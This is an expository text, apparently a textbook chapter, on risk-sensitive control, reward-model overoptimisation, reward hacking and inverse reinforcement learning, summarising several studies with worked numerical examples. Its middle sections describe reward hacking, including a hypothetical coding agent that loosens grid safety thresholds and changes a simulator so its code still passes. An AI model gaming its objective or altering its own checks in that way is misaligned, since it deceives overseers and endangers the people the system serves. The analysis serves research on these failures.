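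The program usually stores a distribution as a fixed number of quantiles. With four equally weighted quantiles, at 12.5%, 37.5%, 62.5% and 87.5%, option B appears to cost nothing, because all four fall within the 90% of cases that cost 0. With ten quantiles, the last one is 80 and the program represents B correctly. A designer who cares about a one-in-1,000 accident would need far more quantiles.

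Small errors also accumulate as the program works backwards through a task. Marthe and colleagues prove that the error in the distribution grows at most with the square of the number of steps. The error in the average of the worst tenth can be ten times as large as the error in the distribution, because that average covers only a tenth of the outcomes.

### Measured results on robots

In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to cross a ten-metre arena with eight obstacles. Each step within half a metre of an obstacle added 1 to the run's cost, and the goal was to keep the average cost of the worst tenth of runs at or below 10. The robot's state included a running cost budget, which serves the same purpose as the stock.

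| Training method | Collisions |
|---|---|
| No safety constraint (TD3) | 15.0% |
| Limit on the mean cost (RCPO) | 4.0% |
| Earlier CVaR method (CVaR-CPO) | 24.0% |
| New method, worst 90% of runs | 12.0% |
| New method, worst half | 10.0% |
| New method, worst tenth | 1.7% |

Focusing on a smaller tail made the robot safer and raised the share of runs in which it reached its goal, from 86.0% to 98.3%. The two aims did not conflict in this task because a robot that crashed could not reach its goal. On a physical robot, the collision rate was 8.0% over 500 trials.

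The comparison does not show that tail criteria are better in general. The earlier CVaR method did worse than using no constraint, and the method that limited the mean cost came close to the best result. The new method's collision rate had a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points across training runs, so the gap between 1.7% and 4.0% could be due to chance.

The training rule also only approximates the stated limit. It raises the weight on the safety penalty when the 90th percentile of cost plus the mean cost exceeds 10. Suppose B's loss of 80 had a chance of 9% instead of 10%. The 90th percentile would be 0 and the mean 7.2, so the rule would not raise the weight, even though the worst tenth of B's outcomes would have an average loss of 72.

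Caution more clearly slowed robots down in *DiffCVaR* (2026), which tested them among more obstacles than they had met in training. The proposed method, which adjusts its level of caution as it goes, collided in 7.8% of runs, compared with 57.6% for ordinary reinforcement learning, but its average trajectory took 2.8 times as long. A comparison method that also used CVaR, but without learning, collided in 59.6% of runs.

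### Attitudes to risk and doubts about the odds

Defenders of expected utility hold that any rational attitude to risk belongs in the utility function. They can accept the exponential criterion because it ranks options by the expected value of a curved function of total cost. They object to CVaR and variance penalties because these violate the independence axiom. Suppose A and B each become part of a larger gamble with a 10% chance of costing 100. The worst tenth of outcomes then averages 100 in both cases, so CVaR no longer distinguishes A from B, though it strongly favoured A before. Adding a risk criterion would also count the same aversion twice if the designer had already raised the cost of the bad outcome from 80 to 200.

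Designers of robust controllers reply that they don't know the probabilities, and Doyle's counterexample is a reason to take small errors in a model seriously. Suppose B's chance of losing 80 is either 5% or 15%, and nobody knows which. An expected-utility maximiser who considers the two equally likely averages them to 10%, gets a mean cost of 8 and chooses B. A robust designer chooses A because B would cost 12 on average if the chance were 15%.

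As the adversary's formula shows, a designer who trusts the probabilities but uses the exponential criterion makes the same choices as one who is neutral about cost but distrusts the probabilities. The two differ in how they respond to more data. Suppose 100,000 trials confirmed that B's loss has a 10% chance. A designer who would then no longer prefer A was worried about the probabilities, while one who still wanted A should change the cost of the loss.

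When data are scarce, a risk criterion alone may give no protection. Someone who tries B ten times has a 35% chance of never seeing the loss. Their estimates of the mean and of the average of the worst tenth are then both zero, so B looks better than A under either criterion.

Löhr and colleagues demonstrate the problem in a simulation. A car can take a long safe route or a shortcut with three hazardous squares. The shortcut has a better average reward, but about 27% of drives along it end in a crash. A program that minimised CVaR using its best estimates took the shortcut until its data included a crash. Their program, which keeps a set of plausible probabilities for each hazard and plans its route using the worst of them, never crashed.

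For B, such a set might include every probability of loss that makes the data at least a twentieth as likely as the best estimate does. After ten trials without a loss, any probability up to 26% would be plausible, and B's worst-case mean would be about 21. After 23 such trials, the worst-case mean would fall below 10, and a designer who is neutral about cost could choose B. The threshold of a twentieth is still a judgement, and a stricter designer would ask for more trials.

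## Checking what the optimiser does with the objective

To predict what a machine will do, you need to know both its objective and its optimiser. For the one-room problem, LQR software returns a gain of 0.618 every time, so anyone who knows the cost function can work out the behaviour. Deep reinforcement learning, which stores the policy in a neural network, returns a policy with a fairly high reward, but which policy it returns depends on the algorithm, the experience it happens to collect and the amount of computation available. A weak optimiser may never find the behaviour that the objective rewards most, and a strong one may find behaviour that the designer never considered.

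### The best reward for a limited learner

In 2009, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto asked which reward a learner should have if someone else's standard decides how well it has done. They had evolution in mind, where the standard is an animal's fitness and the reward is whatever the animal finds pleasant. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, restates the question for engineers. The designer has a utility $U$ for whole histories and picks, from a set of candidates, the reward $R$ that leads the agent to the best history on average:

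$$R^* = \arg\max_R \mathbb{E}\big[U(\text{history}) \mid \text{the agent learns from } R\big].$$

The best candidate reward is at least as good as the designer's own, provided the designer's own is among the candidates. No reward would be better than the designer's own if the agent could maximise any reward perfectly, so any improvement comes from compensating for the agent's limits.

Sorg tested this on a six-by-six grid with worms in one corner and fish in another. Eating a worm is worth 0.04 to the designer and eating a fish 1, but the agent can catch a fish only if it brings an uneaten worm. The agent uses Q-learning and takes a random action one time in ten. For lifetimes of 1,000 to 50,000 steps, Sorg ran a grid search over about 59,000 reward functions. Each function assigns one number to having just eaten a fish, one to having just eaten a worm and one to neither.

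The agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. If it has between 12,000 and 25,000 steps in total, it learns too late to benefit, and the best reward strongly favours worms and strongly penalises fish, the reverse of the designer's ranking. From 26,000 steps, the best reward favours fish and penalises worms, which keeps the agent from eating its bait on the way. Sorg also tested an agent that used the designer's values, shifted by whichever constant worked best. That agent started fishing only when its lifetime reached about 40,000 steps, and with longer lifetimes it still finished about 450 fish behind the agent with the best reward.

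Potential-based shaping could not have produced the reward for short lifetimes, because it never changes the ranking of policies. But a reward fitted to a weak learner can become wrong when the learner improves. An agent with the 25,000-step reward would learn to avoid fish no matter how long it ran, so a designer who adds computing time has to choose the reward again.

### How selection magnifies errors

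Suppose a designer has 100 candidate policies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The policies' true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each score is the true value plus an independent error with the same distribution, so the scores have variance 2. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.5, so the winner's score averages $2.5 \times \sqrt{2}$, or about 3.5.

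The winner's true value is lower. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for a proxy of this kind, in which $V$ is the true value and $E$ the error:

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid \text{score}] = \frac{\text{Var}(V)}{\text{Var}(V) + \text{Var}(E)} \times \text{score}.$$

Here the fraction is one half, so the winner's true value is about 1.8. The errors average zero over all the candidates, but the winner's error tends to be positive because a positive error makes a candidate more likely to win. With a less accurate proxy, whose error variance is 4, the winner would have a higher score of 5.6 but a lower true value of 1.1.

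With normal errors, searching more candidates still helps. It may not help if the errors have *heavy tails*, meaning that very large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. In the Cauchy distribution, a standard example, half of the values lie between −1 and 1, but about one in 16 is beyond ±10. The table compares the two kinds of error, with the true values still normally distributed.

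| Candidates | Normal errors: winner's average score | Normal errors: true value | Cauchy errors: winner's median score | Cauchy errors: true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 46 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 4,600 | 0.0006 |

With Cauchy errors, the top-scoring candidate in a large search is hardly better than one picked at random, because an enormous score almost always comes from an enormous error. A candidate that scores 2.5 has an expected true value of about 0.75, compared with 0.04 for one that scores 46. A designer who knew this would choose a candidate with a moderately high score.

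Independent errors can make a search useless, but in this example they never make the winner worse than average. The winner can be worse than average only if raising the score lowers true value, as when a program is designed to pass the tests instead of doing the task.

### Proxies that are never misleading

A designer might hope for a proxy that leaves things out but never misleads. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this precise. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$. A proxy is *hackable* if some pair of policies has

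$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, and an increase in expected proxy return never lowers the expected true return.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If every policy cleans a fixed set of rooms, a proxy that leaves out only the kitchen is unhackable, because a higher proxy score means cleaning at least one more of the other two rooms, and skipping the kitchen can at most cancel that gain. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone then scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which is worth more to the owner.

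If the robot can act at random, the proxy that left out only the kitchen is hackable too. One policy always cleans the attic and nothing else, for a proxy score of 1 and a true value of 1. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine days in ten, for a proxy score of 0.9 and a true value of 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. If the policies include all random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same value. This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward function increases in one direction across the space of policies. If two rewards increase in different directions, some small change in policy raises the return under one and lowers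 it under the other. The same is true if we consider only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies, because there is still room for such a change. However, useful unhackable proxies always exist for a finite set of policies.

The theorem gives limited cause for alarm, because a single badly ordered pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if no optimiser would ever encounter that pair. The policies that score best under the proxy that omits the kitchen clean both other rooms, so their true reward is at least 2 out of 3. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to cause hacking.

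*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to practice. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states it, a proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and the proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the reference policy. If the reference robot cleans each room on half of all days, its true value is 1.5, and the proxy that leaves out the kitchen is not hackable under this definition.

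### Abrupt failures in more capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested what happens to flawed proxies as agents become more capable. They wrote nine such proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, dosing insulin and playing the video game Riverraid. They then trained agents whose neural networks varied in number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

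In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the proxy reward rose. In four of those five, the true reward fell abruptly once the agents reached a certain size, because the larger agents had found a different kind of policy.

One of these cases involved a car joining a motorway. The true goal was a short average journey time, but the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge while slowing the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road. Suppose there are 20 other cars, and all 21 travel at 25 metres a second if the car merges. If it stops, the others can travel at 28 and the average over all 21 cars rises to 26.7, but the stopped car never completes its journey.

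Pan and colleagues chose flawed proxies deliberately, so five out of nine does not estimate how often ordinary proxies fail. Some flawed proxies worked. In Riverraid, where agents were rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger agents got better game scores because they flew further. But a designer who had tested only small networks on the motorway would have approved the motorway proxy. Checking its correlation with the true reward would not have helped much either, since the correlation was strongly positive in most of the nine cases.

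### Over-optimised reward models

Language models trained from human comparisons have the same problem, because the reward model is a proxy fitted to limited data. Measuring the damage with human judges would be expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a smaller reward model and scored the results with the gold one.

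They measured optimisation by how far the language model had moved from its starting policy. Their measure $d$ is the square root of the relative entropy between the two policies, the same quantity that limited the adversary in the previous section. (Machine-learning researchers usually call it the KL divergence.) For *best-of-n* sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score, the relative entropy is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. The gold score $G$ followed simple curves:

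$$G_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad G_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks halfway to the distance where its gain returns to zero, and the reinforcement-learning curve peaks about 37% of the way. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

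They think $\alpha$ reflects ordinary selection on a noisy score, as with the 100 candidates, and $\beta$ mainly reflects answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing.

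Training directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, does not avoid over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the over-optimisation curve from reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting for length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models to find out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Their theory models answers as independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a relative entropy of at most $K$, the average gain in true reward cannot exceed

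$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Allowing a larger $K$ therefore helps only up to about the logarithm of the amount of data.

In the experiment, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, which were used to fit reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best gold score grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 40%. This formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise, and about 95 to 96% when noise changed a third of them. For the smallest model, $\ln M$ without the square root fitted about equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

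In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the gain levels off but need not fall. Their proxy is the average true reward given the data, so choosing the answer with the highest proxy score cannot lower the true reward on average. The falls that Gao and colleagues measured therefore suggest that real reward models are overconfident about unfamiliar answers. Neither experiment shows how often deployed systems exploit their rewards, because both used a model in place of people.

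### The argument that capable optimisers tend towards catastrophe

Most known cases of reward hacking have done little harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that this changes once an agent is capable enough. Their agent knows how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The proxy reward depends only on outcomes, and the designer fixes it before the agent learns about the environment.

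The paper compares ignorance of how to act with ignorance of what to aim for. A humanoid robot with an untrained controller falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximised a random reward function would do everything it could to bring about the highest-scoring outcome, which might look nothing like the world we know. The harm therefore comes from competence applied to the wrong objective. In a more practical example, a coding agent runs an energy grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes.

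Let $V_0$ be the best expected value of a policy chosen without any information, and let $\varepsilon$ be slightly more than the value of maximising an uninformed reward. (The exact definition adds half a standard deviation.) Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two. Marklund and colleagues prove that to reach the threshold, the proxy must contain at least

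$$\frac{1}{p}\, D(V^\dagger \,\|\, \varepsilon)$$

bits of information about the true reward. $D$ is the relative entropy between two coins that land heads with probabilities $V^\dagger$ and $\varepsilon$. Here $p$ is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might be in. The factor $1/p$ appears because an outcome the designer marks as good may turn out to be unattainable. If each outcome is attainable in only one environment in a million, the proxy needs roughly a million good outcomes before the agent can expect to reach one of them.

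With $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $p$ equal to one in a million, the bound is a manageable 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues get much larger amounts by assuming that specifying a single outcome takes terabytes. But identifying a safe outcome can take far less information than describing one completely. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, ten bits are enough. The bound becomes astronomical only if safe outcomes are astronomically rare. The theorem does not establish that they are, though they may be, since most conceivable arrangements of the world would be useless to people.

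The result depends most on the assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Under this assumption, an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about whether the next one is. In a second theorem, the agent can generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but still not at all between groups.

The best objection is that human values have far more structure than this. Suppose 1,000 yes-or-no features describe an outcome, and it is safe exactly when 20 particular features have the right values, such as "people are alive" and "people can switch the machine off". If every combination is equally likely, only one outcome in a million is safe. But specifying which 20 features matter and what values they need takes only about 158 bits, and the resulting rule classifies every outcome, attainable or not.

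A defender can reply that nobody has written such a rule for human values, and that a capable optimiser will look for outcomes where a learned rule is wrong. A designer can patch each failure once it is known, but Marklund and colleagues argue there are too many possible failures to rule out in advance. So the disagreement is about how well values learned from ordinary cases extend to extreme ones. The theorem does not settle this, because it assumes they extend very little. For the same reason, I think the paper's claim to cover any objective from a modern industrial pipeline is too strong.

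The theorem also assumes that the agent maximises its objective exactly. Marklund and colleagues point out that developers usually stop training early and then freeze the system, so a deployed system does not explicitly optimise the objective. It might still behave as if it did, which a later section discusses. They also prove that, under a mild condition, even a little information about the true reward can be useful if the optimisation is weak enough. For any positive number of bits, some proxy and some strength of optimisation give a value above $V_0$. The proof does not provide a way to find that strength.

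### Penalising distance from a reference policy

The usual way to weaken the optimisation is to penalise the relative entropy between the new policy $\pi$ and a reference policy $\pi_0$, such as the language model before reinforcement learning. The program maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \lambda D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \quad\text{which gives}\quad \pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\hat r(y)/\lambda}$$

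for each answer $y$ with proxy reward $\hat r(y)$. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the new policy closer to the old one.

Suppose the reference model gives an ordinary answer 79.9% of the time, a good one 20% of the time, and one that exploits a flaw in the reward model 0.1% of the time. The reward model scores these answers 0, 2 and 10, but their true values are 0, 2 and −2.

| $\lambda$ | Share of good answers | Share of exploits | Average proxy reward | Average true value |
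|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20% | 0.1% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 23% | 0.3% | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 32% | 2.3% | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 36% | 10% | 1.72 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 6% | 91% | 9.18 | −1.69 |

The proxy reward rises all the way down the table, so the designer cannot use it to choose $\lambda$. The penalty also holds back improvements. At the best setting shown, 32% of answers are good, whereas the ideal policy would give only good answers.

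Relative entropy measures how much the probabilities change, not how much harm the change does. Raising the share of exploits from 0.1% to 10%, while scaling down all other answers proportionally, gives a relative entropy of 0.37 nats. Keeping the best of three answers gives 0.43 nats, even if the reward model is perfect. If the true value falls while the policy is still close to the reference, a small change to the reference policy is probably enough to make harmful answers much more likely. The designer then needs a better reference or a direct constraint on those answers.

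### Stopping early and measuring the true goal

A designer can also stop training before the true value falls. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the starting policy but didn't measurably improve the gold score, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Stopping early is simpler, but it gives up whatever further training would have achieved, and it can come too late if the true reward drops abruptly between two checks, as it might have with the merging car. If the true value peaks almost immediately, the reward model is probably too weak, and collecting more comparisons is likely to help more than changing the stopping rule.

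Choosing when to stop requires a *held-out measure* of the true goal, meaning one that is not used in training. For the best of 100 candidates, an independent test with its own error of variance 1 would give 1.8 on average, which is the candidate's true value. Comparing this with the proxy score of 3.5 would show that the proxy overstates the true value.

Such tests can be expensive, and they become less independent as the designer uses them to choose between systems. If the designer trains 100 systems and keeps the one with the best held-out score, selection inflates that score too, so the final choice needs a fresh test. The held-out measure may also share the proxy's errors. In an early experiment with human feedback, a robot hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball, and more judgements from the same camera angle would not have revealed this. If both measures improve while users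 complain, the measure of the goal is flawed, and limiting the optimiser will not correct it.

### Revising the objective

The remaining remedy is to keep collecting judgements on the system's new behaviour and refit the reward. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same training distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, each with a new reward model, raises the final gold score by $\beta d \ln k$. Using ten rounds instead of one adds $2.3\beta d$, and going from ten to twenty adds another $0.7\beta d$. The extra rounds reduce errors on unfamiliar answers but not the ordinary selection on noise. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proves that, under its assumptions, the best policy for a reward repaired in this way is never worse than the reference policy by the true reward.

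Correcting the reward model with new judgements takes continuing human work, and people have to notice each failure while they can still undo it. If new judgements keep exposing the same exploit, the reward model may lack the information to recognise it, such as a second camera angle on the robot hand. If each revision removes one exploit and training finds a different one, that is some evidence for Marklund and colleagues' view that the failures are too varied to list. In that case, limiting which actions the machine can take is safer than continuing to adjust the reward.

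## Inferring a cost or reward from observed behaviour

So far, the designer has known the goal and looked for behaviour that serves it. Biologists, economists and people who train robots by demonstration often work in the other direction. They watch someone act and try to infer the objective, either to predict what the person will do next or to give a machine the same goal. It is usually easy to find an objective that fits the actions, but many others fit equally well, and some of them would lead a machine to do the opposite of what the person wants.

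### Which controllers are optimal for some cost

Rudolf Kalman posed the problem for linear controllers in his 1964 paper "When is a linear control system optimal?" In the one-room problem, for example, the best gain satisfies $r/q = (1-K)/K^2$, so an observer who sees the controller remove 61.8% of the temperature error each hour can conclude that the cost weights $q$ and $r$ are equal.

This works for any gain between 0 and 1. But a gain of 1.5 also brings the room to 20 degrees, turning an error of 2 degrees into −1 after an hour and 0.5 after two. The formula then gives $r/q = -0.22$, which would mean that the owner likes spending money on heating. No quadratic cost with positive weights makes this controller optimal. *A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System* (2024) recounts that Kalman found, more generally, that some controllers that stabilise a linear system are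 not optimal for any such cost. He also worked out which controllers are optimal for some cost of this kind.

Software can now check this for larger systems. *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (2020) describes a program that searches for weights $Q$ and $R$ that would make a given gain matrix optimal. If none exist, the controller is not optimal for any LQR problem. The same check can improve a controller fitted to an expert's demonstrations. An engineer who accepts only gains that pass it gets the stability and robustness of LQR without having to believe that the expert was minimising anything.

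Mirkin's remark that every controller is optimal for some cost is still true, because he allows costs of any form. For example, the gain of 1.5 is optimal for the cost $(u + 1.5x)^2$, which is zero whenever $u = -1.5x$. Such a cost only restates the controller's behaviour. Kalman's question has an informative answer because he restricted the form of the cost.

Even with that restriction, several costs can fit. Take the frictionless cart from the section on weights, with position $x$, speed $v$, force $f$ and the cost $x^2 + 2v^2 + f^2$. The best controller applies the force $-x - 2v$. The same controller is optimal for $x^2 + 2v^2 + 2xv + f^2$, where the extra term $2xv$ is positive when the cart moves away from its target and negative when it approaches. Since $2xv$ is the rate of change of $x^2$, it adds up to minus the squared starting distance on every run that ends at the target. This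 is potential-based shaping in continuous time, and nobody could tell from recordings of the cart whether the designer had included the term.

Knowing the cost-to-go from every state would not identify the cost either. *On cost design in applications of optimal control* (2021) shows that a family of costs with different weights on effort can share one value function. In the room example, $1.618x^2$ is the cost-to-go for $q = r = 1$, but also for $q = 1.236$ and $r = 0.5$. The best gains for those two costs are 0.62 and 0.76, so an observer would also need to see the behaviour to tell them apart.

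### Inverse reinforcement learning

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the search for a reward function that explains observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the first algorithms for it in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and described every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. If the reward depends only on the state, the condition for each alternative action $a$ is

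$$(P_{\pi} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{\pi})^{-1}R \ge 0.$$

$R$ lists the reward in each state, and $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ contain the probabilities of moving between states under the observed action and the alternative. The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the value of each state if the agent keeps following the observed policy. The inequality therefore requires the next state's expected value to be at least as high under the observed action as under the alternative.

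Suppose a cat always walks from the kitchen to the hall and stays there. Let $k$ and $h$ be its reward per step in the kitchen and the hall, and let the discount factor be 0.9. Walking to the hall has a value of $k + 9h$ and staying in the kitchen has a value of $10k$, so the cat's behaviour is optimal whenever $h \ge k$. An observer can learn only this inequality from the behaviour. Rewards of 1 for the hall and 0 for the kitchen fit, as do 100 and −5. Rewards of 0 and 0 also fit, because every policy is optimal when there is no reward anywhere.

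Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the largest margin. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, this gives the cat 1 for the hall and −1 for the kitchen. Linear programming finds this answer quickly, but the algorithm, not the cat's behaviour, determines the size of the gap between the two rewards.

The size of the gap between $h$ and $k$ matters once the situation changes. Suppose someone mops the floor, and crossing it now reduces the cat's reward by 1. The benefit of reaching the hall is $9(h-k)$. The cat will cross if $h = 1$ and $k = 0$, for a benefit of 9, but not if $h = 0.1$ and $k = 0$, for a benefit of 0.9. Both reward functions fit the earlier behaviour perfectly. An observer could measure the gap by varying how unpleasant the crossing is and finding the point at which the cat stops crossing.

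*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives an algorithm that lets a machine perform nearly as well as an expert in the same setting, even though it may never find the expert's reward. The paper assumes that this reward is a weighted sum of known quantities, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars. If the machine's averages for all of these quantities match the expert's, its total reward matches too, whatever the weights are.

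### Imperfect choices

People do not always choose what they prefer, so an exact fit to optimal behaviour usually fails. The common remedy is to assume that people are more likely, but not certain, to choose better options. In the *noisy-choice* model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to $e^{\beta U}$, where $U$ is the option's utility and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses better options. At $\beta = 0$ all options are equally likely, and when $\beta$ is large the person almost always picks the option with the highest utility. For two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula used for reward models, with the difference in scores multiplied by $\beta$.

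If someone picks tea over coffee 73% of the time, $\beta$ times the utility difference is $\ln(0.73/0.27)$, or about 1. The difference may be 10 with $\beta = 0.1$, if they care a lot but choose carelessly, or 0.1 with $\beta = 10$, if they care little but choose carefully. Observing more choices between tea and coffee makes the estimate of the product more precise but doesn't separate the two factors.

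This is often harmless for a single person. If the same person picks juice over coffee 88% of the time, that product is 2, so their preference for juice over coffee is twice as strong as their preference for tea over coffee, provided $\beta$ is the same in both choices. Comparing two people is harder. Someone who picks tea 95% of the time may like it more than the first person does, or may just pay more attention to the menu. An observer can put both people on the same scale by adding money to one option and finding the amount at which each person picks the two equally often, but this assumes a pound is worth the same to both people.

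Neuroscientists face the same problem with animals. *Learning to select actions shapes recurrent dynamics in the corticostriatal system* fits a Q-learning model to animals' choices by adjusting the learning rate, the discount factor and $\beta$. Such fits usually count each delivery of juice as a reward of 1, so an animal that wants the juice more because it is thirstier can appear to be more careful.

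The model also assumes that mistakes are random. Suppose a driver takes the long way to work nine days in ten because an old map shows the short road as closed. Fitting the noisy-choice model to these choices gives a product of rationality parameter and reward difference of $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, in favour of the long way. Another thousand days of the same behaviour would strengthen the mistaken inference that the driver prefers the longer route.

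### Separating goals from errors

To correct for systematic mistakes, an observer has to know what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether behaviour can reveal a person's goals and mistakes at once. They describe a person as a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, the possibly flawed process that turns a reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$.

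Suppose a tenant switches a heater on below 20 °C and off otherwise. At least four explanations fit every observation:

| What the tenant wants | How the tenant chooses | What a helpful machine would do |
|---|---|---|
| A room at 20 °C | Picks good plans | Keep the room at 20 |
| A room far from 20 °C | Always picks the worst plan | Open the windows in winter |
| To press "on" below 20 and "off" otherwise | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | Leave the switch alone |
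| Nothing | Follows a fixed rule | Anything |

Any reward function can fit the observed behaviour, because the planner may be one that ignores reward. An observer who assumes nothing about the planner may therefore choose very badly on the tenant's behalf. Whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward function that fits the data and under which that policy is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

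Scientists normally choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue that this preference does not help here. The explanation in the first row of the table is compact because "wants 20 degrees" summarises a great deal of behaviour, but a program for the third row can use the same summary. It can work out what someone who wants 20 degrees would do, then declare those actions to be the goal in one extra line. This makes it only slightly longer than the program for the first row, however complicated the behaviour is.

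Reversing the goal takes only two minus signs, one for the reward and one for the planner, so the second row is about as simple as the first, and it fits the behaviour in every environment. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh had shown that watching someone in enough environments can remove the ambiguity about the cat, but their result assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the odd ones, because it has to include the size of every human bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. The argument about reversed goals does not rely on this conjecture, but both depend on choosing a "reasonable" programming language, since any explanation can be the shortest in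 a contrived language.

In practice, researchers respond by adding assumptions. Several allow a short list of known biases, such as impatience or limited planning, and infer these along with the preferences. Others start from a nearly rational planner, or learn the planner from tasks in which they already know the person's goal. Armstrong and Mindermann accept all this, and point out that people judge each other's goals every day and often agree, so people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. When we say that the tenant wants a warm room, we assume that tenants are roughly competent with switches. Few people would dispute that, but a similar assumption of competence is much harder to justify for an addict or a gambler.

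Another reply is to collect different data. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, treats the person and the robot as partners who both act to maximise the person's reward, which only the person knows. The person then has a reason to teach. Someone making tea alone opens just one cupboard, but someone teaching a robot might open the others too, to show what is in them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting as if alone is not the best strategy in such a partnership. The robot could also ask people directly, but their answers are behaviour too, and relying on them assumes that people know what they want and mean what they say.

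### Noise and smooth movements

Human movement is useful for testing inferred objectives because experimenters can measure it precisely and alter the task. A hand can reach a cup along infinitely many paths, but people's hands follow much the same one, with a speed that rises and falls smoothly. Early models explained this by assuming that the brain minimises jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. These models fit the movements well, but nobody could explain why the brain would minimise jerk.

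In 1998, Christopher Harris and Daniel Wolpert proposed a more plausible goal: ending the movement in the right place. They assumed that the standard deviation of the noise in a muscle command is proportional to the size of the command. If a command of size $u$ adds a variance of $cu^2$, two commands of half the size add $2c(u/2)^2$, which is half as much. Abrupt movements need large commands and therefore end less accurately. Minimising the error at the end of the movement therefore produces smooth movements, even though the objective has no term for smoothness.

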